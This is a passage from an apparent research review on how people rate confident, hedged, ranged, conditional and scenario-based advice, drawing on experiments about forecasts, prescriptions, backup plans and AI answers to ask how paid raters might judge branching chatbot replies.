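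These studies may overstate how well people receive uncertain advice, because the advice was about ball games and every fan knows that favourites can lose. The people judging the advice also had money at stake, whereas a paid rater judges advice meant for somebody else. Even so, these studies are the most direct tests of the claim that people penalize advisers for being honest about uncertainty, and the results mostly contradict that claim for probabilities and ranges.

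### Following advice that comes with a range

People might like advisers who are honest about uncertainty and still follow the ones who sound confident. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested this in 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who predicted sports results, deaths from COVID-19, or the preferences of people who had answered an earlier survey. Participants first made their own prediction, then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. The forecast was either a best guess alone or a best guess with a confidence interval, which is a range that has a stated chance of containing the right answer. For a football game, half of the participants might read that the model's best prediction was 45 total points, and the other half would also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit the forecast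 or their own prediction, with a bonus for accuracy.

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the forecast more when it had an interval, and in seven of those the difference was statistically significant. In the other, a baseball study, the interval made almost no difference. The effect was small. In the largest study, of 3,842 football fans, participants chose the model's forecast 33.1% of the time with an interval and 30.4% without one. In the study about survey answers, the share rose from 34.8% to just under 41% with an interval, and a 95% interval worked about as well as a 75% one. In the study of COVID-19 deaths, participants moved 52% of the way to the model's forecast with an interval and 48% without one.

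Gaertig and Simmons offer two explanations. People may not believe an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen, and those whose own guess falls outside the interval may take that as a sign that their guess is wrong.

The interval did not help people tell good advice from bad. In one study, people received random computer-generated forecasts presented as a human adviser's, and adding an interval still raised the share who followed them from 31.1% to 35.4%. Another study compared good advice with random advice and found no difference in the interval's effect. So an interval can make advice more persuasive without making it more useful. If raters come to like conditional answers, chatbots could likewise learn to add conditions that are irrelevant to the decision.

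In all of these studies the best guess stayed the same, and people could use it whether or not they read the interval. A conditional answer without a default doesn't give people a best guess to use.

### Knowable facts and chance events

Rude, Fox and Hershfield suggest that people want different kinds of forecasts depending on whether uncertainty comes from missing knowledge (epistemic) or from chance (aleatory). In their conference presentation, *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, they report five studies comparing point forecasts (a single number) with ranges.

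In the first, 299 people imagined investing $2,500 in a company. One adviser said the holding would be worth $6,000 in ten years, and the other said $5,000 to $7,000. Participants tended to find the range more credible if they thought the return depended more on chance than on missing knowledge, and the single number more credible if they thought the return was knowable. The same pattern appeared for contractors' bids and climate projections, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43 across the three topics.

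People who see chance everywhere might also differ from others in other ways, so the next study varied how random the outcome seemed. Seven hundred people judged five candidates for a job as a stock trader, whose forecasts of a share price varied from a single figure of $575 to a range of $495 to $655. Some participants saw a chart of the investment's past performance in absolute terms, meant to make it look knowable, while others saw a chart of relative changes, meant to make it look random. Those who saw relative changes gave more credit to candidates who offered ranges and were more inclined to hire them. Two further studies, on the size of a court settlement and on weight loss from a fitness programme, used articles to make the outcome seem knowable or random. The results went in the same direction, although one of the four comparisons narrowly missed statistical significance.

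A final study gave 199 people estimates of the total points in two basketball games, one played three days earlier and one due that night. Only the date differed between the games. The estimates for both varied in precision, from exactly 203 points to anywhere between 140 and 260. People thought better of those who gave narrower estimates for the game already played, but for the upcoming game they thought best of those whose ranges were neither very narrow nor very wide.

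By this account, Sah and colleagues' participants trusted confidence because the weights of the people in the photographs were already known, while Gaertig and Simmons's participants accepted ranges because the games had not yet been played. But in five experiments for an Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, Woo (2025) varied whether an adviser's wording suited the kind of uncertainty involved and found that participants paid only limited attention to the match. These results may differ from Rude and colleagues' partly because Woo varied phrases, while Rude and colleagues varied the width of numerical forecasts. People may notice that a range is too wide more easily than that a phrase is slightly wrong.

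Woo also found that participants with clear information often became less confident in their own answer when an adviser agreed with them but sounded unsure. The effect was most consistent when the adviser was an expert and the participant was much more confident than the adviser.

In the lease example, a rater who thinks a competent adviser should be able to work out whether the client will renew may find "if your client renews" evasive, while a rater who thinks nobody can know yet may find "sign the lease" reckless. This is an extrapolation, because Rude and colleagues did not test conditional advice.

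### Who is judging

Some people distrust confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, to measure how reflective participants were. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation suggested that the outcome was close to certain. This reversal appeared both when people evaluated one forecaster and when they chose between two.

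Price and Stone had found what looks like the opposite. In their third experiment, students with a greater "need for cognition", a taste for effortful thinking, seemed to like the overconfident adviser more. But a person can enjoy thinking hard and still fall for a wrong answer that seems obvious. The newer research measures a different trait, the habit of checking a first impression, which is closer to what people need to resist a confident tone. If the newer finding carries over to AI answers, a company that recruits careful raters could get different labels from one that recruits quick raters, even with identical instructions.

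Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who make several predictions seem more expert when their confidence varies. An adviser can even gain by lowering their average confidence, provided they are confident about some predictions and cautious about others. People apparently read the variation as a sign that the adviser can tell easy questions from hard ones. Someone who has used the same chatbot for months can observe this variation, but a rater who sees a single answer to a single question can't, and so can't reward it.

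### After the outcome

People judge a forecast differently once they know what happened. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) asked participants about two geologists who both predicted that lava from an eruption would most likely flow 30 km. One gave a range of 25 to 35 km and the other 5 to 55 km. Before learning the outcome, 88% of participants thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain, and 87% thought this geologist used more advanced models.

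The lava then flowed 45, 55 or 65 km, depending on the version participants read. All three distances were outside the narrow range. Although both geologists had named the same most likely distance, participants judged the one who gave the narrow range to be clearly more wrong. They judged the wide range to be about equally correct whether the lava flowed 45 km or 55 km, which was the edge of that range.

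A second experiment used two forecasts that could describe the same beliefs. One geologist gave a 50% chance that floodwater would extend 4 to 7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance that it would extend 2 to 9 km. A 50% range should miss half the time, but when the water stopped at 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, participants still rated the narrow forecast 3.17 out of 7 for correctness and the wide one 6.06. Teigen and colleagues call this the boundary effect, because people sort outcomes into those inside and outside the range, however arbitrary its edges are.

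The choice between words and numbers can also affect how much credibility an adviser loses. In experiments published in 2017 and 2018, Jenkins, Harris and Lark looked at forecasters who had called an event improbable before it happened. Those who had said "a 20% chance" kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely". A likely reason is that people hear "unlikely" as advice to ignore the possibility, while "a 20% chance" draws their attention to it. For high probabilities, forecasters who said "likely" kept about as much credibility as those who gave the matching number.

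These results give advisers a reason to be precise if people will judge the advice before the event, as raters usually do, and to be vague if people will judge it afterwards. A branching answer that covers every case resembles the geologist's wide range, so a rater could think it weak even if a user later thought it wise. Neither judgement would show whether the advice for each case was good.

### Does an "if" sound like doubt?

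The distinction between the adviser's doubt and uncertain advice fits most of these findings. "I am not sure" lowers ratings because people who can't check the adviser treat it as evidence about the adviser. "There is a 57% chance" describes the event, and it can even show that the adviser has studied it. But the distinction doesn't explain why Price and Stone's cautious adviser lost to a bolder one although both gave probabilities, or why "probably" lowered ratings but "more likely" did not.

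Under this distinction, conditional advice counts as uncertain advice, because "sign if your largest client renews" describes what the outcome depends on, not how confident the adviser is. Raters who read it that way should not mark it down for lack of confidence.

But the wordings that Gaertig and Simmons's participants responded well to all implied a prediction. People who are given a 57% chance of a Cubs win can pick the Cubs, and people who are given a range of 197 to 217 points can pick the midpoint. A conditional answer leaves the choice open until someone knows whether the condition holds. Raters could penalize it for that reason alone, even if they think the adviser is confident, well informed and right. Testing how people respond to probabilities can't reveal such a penalty, because people can use a probability to choose right away.

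## How do people judge advice given as scenarios or with a fallback plan?

People generally accept advice that comes with a fallback plan or a set of scenarios, and often call it useful. The experiments in this section test advice with conditions rather than advice that expresses doubt, so they are closer to branching answers than the studies of confident and hesitant advisers are. Only one result looks like a penalty for adding branches, which is that experts seem less competent if they reveal several backup plans while the first plan is still under way. But people also give good ratings to scenarios that make their own forecasts worse, so their ratings of advice are a poor guide to how well they decide after receiving it.

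### Experts with a backup plan

"Restart the router, and if that doesn't work, replace the cable" is close to a branching answer, but it includes a default. The user knows what to do now and needs the second half only if restarting fails. The branching reply about the lease is harder to use because the owner can't act on either half until the client decides.

Palmeira and Polman (2025), in *Backup Plans*, compared how competent experts seem when they reveal a backup plan in advance with how competent they seem when they reveal it only after the first plan has failed. They ran 11 experiments covering health care, car repair, IT support and consumer advice, according to *Look smarter* (2026), a summary from the USF Muma College of Business, where Palmeira works.

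Participants thought less of experts who waited to offer a backup plan, even though people expect experts to have one. This penalty disappeared when the researchers prompted participants to think about what an expert would do if the first plan failed. Without the prompt, people may have assumed that a late backup plan was improvised.

Palmeira and Polman found no penalty for revealing one backup plan early, whether the first plan had failed, had succeeded or was still under way. The business school's summary also reports that experts who shared a backup plan early seemed more prepared and competent, and that clients were more willing to stay with them after a setback.

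The result for successful first plans is more surprising. Offering a backup did the expert no harm, even though it proved unnecessary and the client had spent time on it for nothing. The comparison here is presumably with experts who never mentioned a backup, since nobody needs one after a success. If so, this is one of the closest things in this literature to a test of a single answer against the same answer with a backup.

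Paid raters are in much the same position as the participants who judged an expert while the first plan was under way. In that situation too, revealing one backup plan did no harm, but revealing several made the expert seem less competent. The business school's summary suggests that multiple plans can signal uncertainty. If so, people took the extra plans as a sign of doubt, much as they take "I'm not sure". But participants could also have concluded that an expert with three fallbacks expects the first plan to fail, or found the list tiresome.

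These explanations have different implications for a chatbot. If people dislike several backup plans because the adviser seems to expect failure, that dislike may not extend to branches that cover different circumstances. A third backup plan is useful only if the first two fail, so each added plan casts some doubt on the earlier ones. An adviser who says what to do if the client renews, leaves or asks for a discount has not implied that any of that advice will fail. But if people dislike the amount of text, they would dislike three branches as much as three backup plans. Palmeira and Polman's finding therefore suggests that one fallback is safe and several are risky, but it doesn't show that people dislike branching answers as such.

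The penalty for late disclosure also matters for chatbots. If a chatbot gives a single plan that fails, and the user comes back and gets a second one, that user is in the same position as the participants who learned of the backup late, and may think less of the chatbot. A rater who saw only the first reply would miss this drawback of giving a single plan.

### Prescriptions with a condition attached

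Doctors routinely give conditional advice when they write a "delayed prescription". A patient with a cough or a sore throat gets a prescription for an antibiotic and is told to take it only if the symptoms get worse or fail to improve within a few days. This meets the main requirements for a useful condition because the patient can tell in time whether it holds and has a default until then, which is to wait.

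*Delayed antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections* (Stuart, Hounkpatin and colleagues, 2021) combined the individual records of 55,682 patients from 13 studies, nine of them randomized trials. Only eight of the studies, with about 5,300 patients, recorded patient satisfaction. On a four-point scale, patients given a delayed prescription were 0.09 points more satisfied than patients given no antibiotic, and not significantly less satisfied than patients given an antibiotic to take immediately.

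The first comparison is a poor test of how people judge conditions, because one group received a prescription and the other didn't. The second is a better test of whether people mind the "if", because both groups received a prescription and only one was told to wait. Individual trials vary more than the pooled result suggests. The *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* lists two British studies in which patients with delayed prescriptions were less satisfied than the control group, significantly so in one. A New Zealand study found them more satisfied, though not significantly, and a Spanish trial found no significant difference between immediate prescriptions and two kinds of delayed ones. Some patients may mind the condition, but the trials don't show a consistent penalty.

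Satisfaction also roughly matched the medical results. Stuart and colleagues found no difference in symptom severity two to four days after the consultation. The illness lasted 11.4 days on average with a delayed prescription and 10.9 with an immediate one. At follow-up, these patients were judging advice they had received for their own illness, so the findings apply more to users than to paid raters.

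*Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units* (Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight trauma centres introduced a tool that uses scenarios to discuss the prognosis of seriously injured older adults. The centres used it with more than 1,300 patients. Clinicians reported that it helped their teams and the patients' families, although they also reported practical obstacles and some resistance to introducing it. The project shows that professionals can give advice as scenarios on a large scale, but not how families would have rated it against a single prognosis, because the benefit to families is the clinicians' impression.

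### Scenarios beside a sales forecast

Companies often give planners a sales forecast from a statistical model along with scenarios, which are short, plausible accounts of how the future might unfold. The planners can accept the forecast or change it, and the size of the change is a measure of how much they rely on it. Dilek Önkal, Sinan Gönül, Paul Goodwin and their colleagues have studied how scenarios affect this reliance.

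In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013) gave participants past mobile phone sales figures and a model's forecasts. Some also received a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario or both. Participants made their own forecasts, including a best case and a worst case, and also agreed on forecasts in groups.

Gönül's section of *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting research, reports that people who read only the worst-case scenario lowered their predictions the most. Those who read only the best-case scenario made larger adjustments to the model's forecasts and became more confident in their own. Optimistic scenarios also led people to raise the bottom of their predicted range towards the model's forecast, while pessimistic ones led them to lower the top. Reading about one possible future seems to have made people take the opposite one less seriously.

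It is less clear whether scenarios made people accept the model's forecast more or less. Gönül's review mentions larger adjustments after optimistic scenarios, but conference slides on the same experiment, *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020), say that scenarios reduce the size of adjustments. These statements could both be true if they compare different groups, but as they stand they are weak support for any claim about acceptance. A later review by the same researchers, *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2023), supports the slides' account. It concludes that scenarios have mixed merit because they can lead forecasters to accept a model's point forecast more readily but also to underestimate its uncertainty.

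Their 2023 chapter adds an experiment on the tone and extremity of scenarios, and its results generally agree with the review. The 2020 slides describe an experiment of this kind, in which 118 people saw past demand for 18 products, with a model's forecast and one scenario for each. Depending on the group, the scenarios were either optimistic or pessimistic, and either weakly or strongly worded. The researchers then paired each person who had read optimistic scenarios with one who had read pessimistic ones, and asked the 59 pairs to agree on joint forecasts. Both the outlook of the scenarios and the strength of their wording significantly affected individual forecasts. In the pairs, the effect of strongly worded optimism depended on how strongly worded the pessimism was.

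If this carries over to chatbots, the tone of a branch could change a user's expectations even when the facts and the forecast stay the same. A business owner might well plan differently after reading "if your client leaves, money may be tight" than after reading "if your client leaves, you face ruin", though both describe the same circumstance. Raters could react to tone too, so a fair comparison of conditional and single answers also has to hold it constant.

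### Helpful in the eyes of the reader

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested whether scenarios improve decisions as well as forecasts. They recruited 68 business students taking a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student saw 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets, forecast demand for the next week, and decided how many units of each product to make, up to a total of 750.

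One group saw only the past demand. A second group also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read strongly worded versions. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described good reviews and possible higher demand. The pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part, which could halt production and put customers off.

The researchers generated the demand figures as random variation around 125 units, so they knew 125 was the best forecast for every product.

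| | No scenarios | Mild pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average forecast error (units) | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Average customer service level | 44.9% | 42.2% | 42.6% |
| Expected total sales (units) | 665 | 628 | 643 |
| Agreement that scenarios were useful for forecasting (1 to 5) | – | 4.38 | 4.25 |

Students who read scenarios made significantly less accurate forecasts and worse production plans, although they agreed that the scenarios were useful, realistic and provided important extra information. A commercial forecasting program that had only the past figures had an average error of 10.7.

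The poor forecasts seem to explain the poor plans. Goodwin and colleagues recalculated each plan as if the student had started from the program's forecast, and made every plan use the full 750 units. The groups then no longer differed significantly.

The researchers attribute the poor forecasts to students focusing on whichever scenario matched the latest movement in demand and discounting the other. Even without scenarios, people who forecast from a graph give too much weight to the last point. If demand has just dropped, a scenario about a supplier dispute seems to explain the drop, so a random dip looks like the start of a decline. For one phone, demand had averaged about 122 units and fell to 99 in the last week. The researchers' statistical model implies that students without scenarios forecast about 99 on average and students with them about 92, while the right answer was 125.

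The scenarios did not correct overconfidence either, although that is a common reason for providing them. Students in all three groups greatly underestimated how much demand could vary, and the groups did not differ significantly. Goodwin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schnaars and Topol (1987), in which optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios made forecasters more confident but not more accurate.

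The study is small, and demand was random, so neither scenario had any bearing on it. A supplier dispute matters to a real company, and "expect lower sales if the dispute isn't settled by March" could help a planner who can check. The students also had to turn two stories into one number without knowing how likely either story was. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant scenarios without odds can do harm, but it doesn't show that relevant branches with odds would.

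The result is still a reason for caution about ratings, because the students approved of scenarios that had misled them, even though they had read them closely and used them for a real task. A rater who only reads a reply is less likely to notice such a problem. Raters who liked scenarios as much as these students did would favour branches that make decisions worse instead of penalizing them.

### When one branch changes how people see the other

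Seeing two opposite scenarios can distort how people judge each one. In two experiments, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, asked people to forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario would come true. Some saw only that scenario, while others also saw the opposite one. Those who saw both made higher forecasts for the best case and lower forecasts for the worst case, and were more confident in them. The second scenario should not have affected their forecasts, since it described a different possible future.

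This confidence was in their own forecasts, not in an adviser, so it doesn't show that branching answers make advisers look knowledgeable. It does suggest that people can read about two possible futures without feeling less certain.

The contrast could make a condition seem more valuable than it is. In the lease example, the condition was worth 32 to the owner, but it would seem worth 40 if reading both branches made the possible loss of 80 feel like 100. A rater might then favour the branching answer because they overvalue the condition. This is only a possibility, since the experiments did not test preferences between kinds of answer.

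### Choosing a strategy that holds up

Scenarios did better in an experiment where people had to choose a strategy. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend how to manage a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. All participants used a computer tool to explore a large set of options, but some saw the uncertainty described through scenarios and others saw a forecast. According to the Center for Climate Systems Research's project page, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the forecasts were best-estimate probabilities, so the experiment compared scenarios with advice that also expressed uncertainty, not with a prediction stated as certain.

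Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but participants who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose robust strategies, which perform well across the full range of possible futures. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to those participants paying more attention to the worst cases.

A robust choice is not always the best one. Suppose the landlord also offers a one-year lease, worth +40 to the owner if the client renews and −10 if the client leaves. With a 60% chance of renewal, the one-year lease is worth 20 on average and the three-year lease 28. An owner who trusts the odds and can absorb a loss would choose three years. An owner who doubts the 60%, or whose firm would not survive a loss of 80, should choose one year. Scenarios that draw attention to the bad case help owners who should choose one year but may mislead the owner who can take the risk.

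The task probably explains much of the difference between the fishery and phone results. The students needed a single number somewhere between the two stories, and paying attention to either story moved their estimates away from it. In the fishery, participants needed a strategy that would work in both good and bad futures, so it helped to think about the bad ones. Branching advice may therefore suit people who ask for a plan better than people who ask for a forecast, even if both groups like it equally.

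Recent research on scenarios still focuses on how people think with them. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on a planning method meant to prepare risk assessors for events they would not otherwise expect. Participants worked through a simulated planning exercise, whereas a chatbot's user receives finished scenarios.

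One version of the fishery tool offered scenarios and the other offered probabilities. Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal to attach a probability to each scenario would combine the two. For example, an adviser could tell the owner, "There's a 60% chance that your client renews, and then you should sign; if not, ask for one year." This might keep people's attention on the bad case without letting them exaggerate how likely it is, but these experiments did not test whether it improves decisions or whether people would rate it above a plain "sign the lease".

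## Do people who use AI for advice favour plain, confident answers?

People rely more on an AI's answer when it sounds certain or gives no sign of doubt, and they check or reject it more often when it opens with a hedge. But relying less on an answer that expresses doubt is often sensible, and users do not consistently favour plain answers on other measures. In one experiment, they were more satisfied with an AI that asked questions before giving advice. Most of this evidence concerns hedges and some concerns clarifying questions, but none of the experiments compares a conditional answer with a single answer.

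A user has several advantages over a paid rater. The owner deciding on the lease will pay the rent, knows things about the client that the chatbot doesn't, and will eventually find out whether the client renews. Experiments on AI advice seldom reproduce these conditions. Most participants answer set questions or decide for an invented person, so their situation is often closer to a rater's than to the owner's.

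### Plain statements pass for confident ones

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment using phrases they had collected from chatbots in 2023. Twenty-five participants imagined playing a trivia game with an AI agent, Marvin. They saw a question about an obscure capital city and only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it was hedged. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" as much as on confident ones. If this carries over to advice, people would rely on "Sign the lease" as much as on "I'm certain you should sign the lease".

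Three more groups of 25 participants saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds, with feedback after each decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking up the answer instead. In the first group, Marvin's confident answers were always right and its hedged answers always wrong. After about 20 rounds, participants in this group relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. They avoided hedged answers because the hedges reliably marked errors, not because they were penalizing the wording itself.

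In the second group, Marvin gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% of the time in the remaining 30, when Marvin's wording was reliable again. In the third group, Marvin hedged five right answers, and participants' accuracy was lower at first, at 66%, but then rose to 98%. Confident errors therefore hurt later decisions more than needless doubt did, but the study tracked this for only 30 rounds of a game. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

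The task was trivia, where the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking, so there was no reason to give a conditional answer. The capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott, and "perhaps" could only mean that Marvin didn't know. Anyone who doubted Marvin could also look up the answer, whereas the owner can't look up a decision that the client hasn't made.

### When relying less is the right response

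Researchers have to make hedges unrelated to errors to distinguish justified caution from a dislike of hedges. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this in *I'm Not Sure, But* by adding hedges at random. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on exactly four of the questions. One of these groups saw plain answers, and the other two saw hedges on half of the answers, phrased in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI. All participants could use any other source they liked.

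| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Participants given answers with first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and were correct more often than those given plain answers. Both differences were statistically significant, but the smaller differences for impersonal hedges were not. An exploratory analysis suggests that participants became more accurate mainly by rejecting more of the AI's wrong answers.

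The hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, but participants could not know that. They could reasonably treat "I'm not sure" as a warning, so their lower agreement does not show a prejudice against the wording.

How much participants wanted to use the system is better evidence of a penalty. All three versions were right equally often, and participants made better decisions with first-person hedges than with plain answers, but they were less keen to use the version with those hedges. One called it "very non-committal". However, participants said this after a single session, and Kim and colleagues did not measure whether they would come back.

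By contrast, participants who saw impersonal hedges wanted to use the system at least as much as those who saw only plain answers. They did take the hedges seriously, agreeing with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the unhedged ones. Apparently people can doubt an answer without becoming less willing to use the system that gave it.

Participants' explanations are consistent with this. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed the uncertainty to conflicting information or a hard question (51.5%, against 41.3% for first-person hedges) and less often to the AI's own limitations (7.4% against 20.7%). This matches the distinction Gaertig and Simmons found between unsure human advisers and uncertain advice. Conditional answers may avoid the penalty for the same reason, but Kim and colleagues did not test them.

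Whether relying less on the AI helps users depends on how often it is right. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, and when it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy by 3.0 points. These rough figures imply that hedging at random helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. For impersonal hedges, which had larger effects in both directions, the threshold is about 43%. An AI that is right 90% of the time would therefore make its users' decisions worse by hedging at random, and would have to hedge mainly on answers that were likely to be wrong.

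### What people infer from wording and length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. They had the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began "I am sure".

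Participants were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra words did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

A branching answer might therefore gain some credibility from its length. But the extra words in these explanations supported a single answer, while those in a branching answer describe alternatives.

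Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. There, people's estimates followed the model's accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Most participants didn't know enough to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

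Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search the internet when an answer seemed doubtful, and their accuracy improved. A hedge may therefore improve decisions only when the user can act on it. Stating a condition has an advantage here, because the user learns which fact to find out.

Users may also want to know where an AI's uncertainty comes from. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on medical questions, several participants complained that they couldn't tell how the system had arrived at the uncertainty values it showed, which made the values hard to use. Many participants said they checked answers even when the system showed no uncertainty, because they knew AI makes mistakes. Others said they simply trusted the AI.

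### Satisfaction with an AI that asks first

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that users were not annoyed when an AI asked questions before giving advice, which suggests that they did not mainly want a quick, plain answer. In the study, 180 people each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock, with a list of requirements for each. The AI advised half of them immediately and first asked the other half two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves.

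Participants who answered questions were more satisfied with the AI (5.3 versus 4.9 out of 7) and felt that it understood their needs better (5.4 versus 4.9). Most did not think the questions took much effort to answer. Their trust in the AI did not differ significantly.

They also checked its advice less. On average they spent 55 seconds reading a reply before evaluating it, while the other group spent 81 seconds. They accepted 60% of replies without changes, compared with 46% in the other group.

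Some of that extra acceptance was justified, because the advice reflected preferences people had just given, while the other group's advice matched their preferences only by chance. Requests for a change based on personal preference fell from 19% of replies to 11%.

But the researchers had planted an error in two of every three replies, which broke one of the stated requirements. Acceptance of sound replies rose from 61% to 76% when the AI asked questions, and acceptance of flawed replies rose almost as much, from 39% to 52%. Participants were especially likely to accept a flawed reply if the error concerned something the AI had asked about. For example, a person who wanted to install the lock themselves and needed it within a week might get a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Higher satisfaction was therefore a poor guide to whether the advice was sound.

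Each question had only two possible replies, so the AI could have given a branching answer instead of asking, such as "If you want to install the lock yourself, order this one; if not, book this installer." Zheng and colleagues did not test branching answers. Their result shows that people can like an adviser who doesn't answer immediately, but the participants' satisfaction could have come from the questions, the better-fitting advice, or both.

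The questions were also easy to answer because they were about the participants' own preferences rather than something still undecided, like the client's renewal.

### Advice about money and health

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that putting money at stake did not significantly increase people's willingness to withhold an answer. Access to AI advice sharply reduced it, although participants could still decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI advice declined 36% of the time, and those who could ask an AI declined far less often. Access to advice also made people much more confident, whether or not money was at stake.

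For the lease, waiting until the client decides is the equivalent of declining to answer. If advice makes people less willing to wait, an owner who reads "sign the lease" may sign before learning a fact that would have changed the decision. A conditional answer might prevent this by giving the owner a reason to wait. That is a guess, since the experiments compared having AI advice with not having it, rather than different forms of advice.

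Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, asked 285 US adults to judge personal-finance advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. The facts, figures and recommendation were the same in all three styles. Participants preferred the planner's style even when the advice had no label identifying its author.

People can therefore prefer one presentation to another even when the recommendation is identical. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), which appears to report on the same participants, describes the AI style as neutral and analytical and the planner's style as structured and based on principles. Tone and the format of the reasoning changed together, so the experiment can't show whether people preferred a more confident tone or a different format.

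Kapadia and colleagues used four kinds of judgement by participants, including whether the advice acknowledged risks, to explain their trust in the advice and their willingness to follow it. The full statistical model, which also included ratings of quality and trust, accounted for 82.9% of the variation in willingness to follow the advice. That figure is weak evidence about the effect of mentioning risks, because someone who likes a piece of advice tends to rate it highly on everything. Participants were also judging advice for a fictional person and saying what they would do in that person's place.

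*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared a generic disclaimer with several fuller explanations of a chatbot's risks. People who saw the fuller explanations were generally less comfortable relying on the chatbot instead of ordinary search, and the decline was largest and most consistent for medical questions. These were warnings about the chatbot as a whole, not hedges within an answer. If the warnings are accurate, they are meant to reduce trust somewhat, so it would be wrong to count all of the decline as a penalty for honesty.

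### What people who ask for advice receive

*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026) studied 16,447 requests for advice from public chat logs, excluding healthcare. A language model coded the chatbots' replies for several features, including whether they gave a direct answer, asked for clarification or used hedges, and how many options they recommended. The paper's figures imply that about half of all replies gave a direct answer and about 8% asked for clarification.

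The replies varied with how people phrased their requests. Baek and colleagues sorted the requests into six styles, four of which are shown here.

| Style of request | Direct answer | Asked for clarification | Average number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 67% | 6.7% | 3.98 |
| Detailed requirements | 59% | 6.8% | 3.65 |
| Long, with little relevant information | 19% | 8.1% | 0.82 |
| Vague, but about the user's own situation | 44% | 11.9% | 2.67 |

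The chatbots seldom gave a direct answer to people who wrote long messages with little relevant information, and were not significantly more likely to ask them for clarification than to ask people with typical requests. People who were just as vague but described their own situation more briefly got more clarifying questions. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for topic, length and chatbot, but the study can't show that the phrasing caused them.

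Baek and colleagues call these features of the replies "outcomes", but they did not measure what happened to the users, such as whether they were satisfied, followed the advice or came back. The low rate of clarifying questions measures only what the chatbots did, so it is not evidence that users dislike such questions.

The coding also has no category for conditional answers. The branching reply about the lease would probably count as two options, and coders could disagree about whether it was a direct answer. Direct answers were the hardest feature to code. When two people checked a sample of 100, one agreed with the language model on direct answers no better than chance until the researchers applied the definition more strictly. Both did confirm the low rate for long, uninformative requests.

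The study used only the user's first message and the chatbot's first reply. The user's next message could reveal more, because someone given a branching answer might supply the missing fact, thank the chatbot, or demand to just be told what to do.

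## What do the labels of paid raters show?

Paid raters choose answers with a hedge slightly less often than those without one, and in at least one large dataset they clearly mark down replies that avoid answering. The analysis that comes closest to measuring conditional answers found almost no effect on raters' choices. Most of the other evidence concerns hedges, vagueness or clarifying questions, so it applies only indirectly to conditional answers such as "sign the lease if your largest client renews."

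### From a claim to a count

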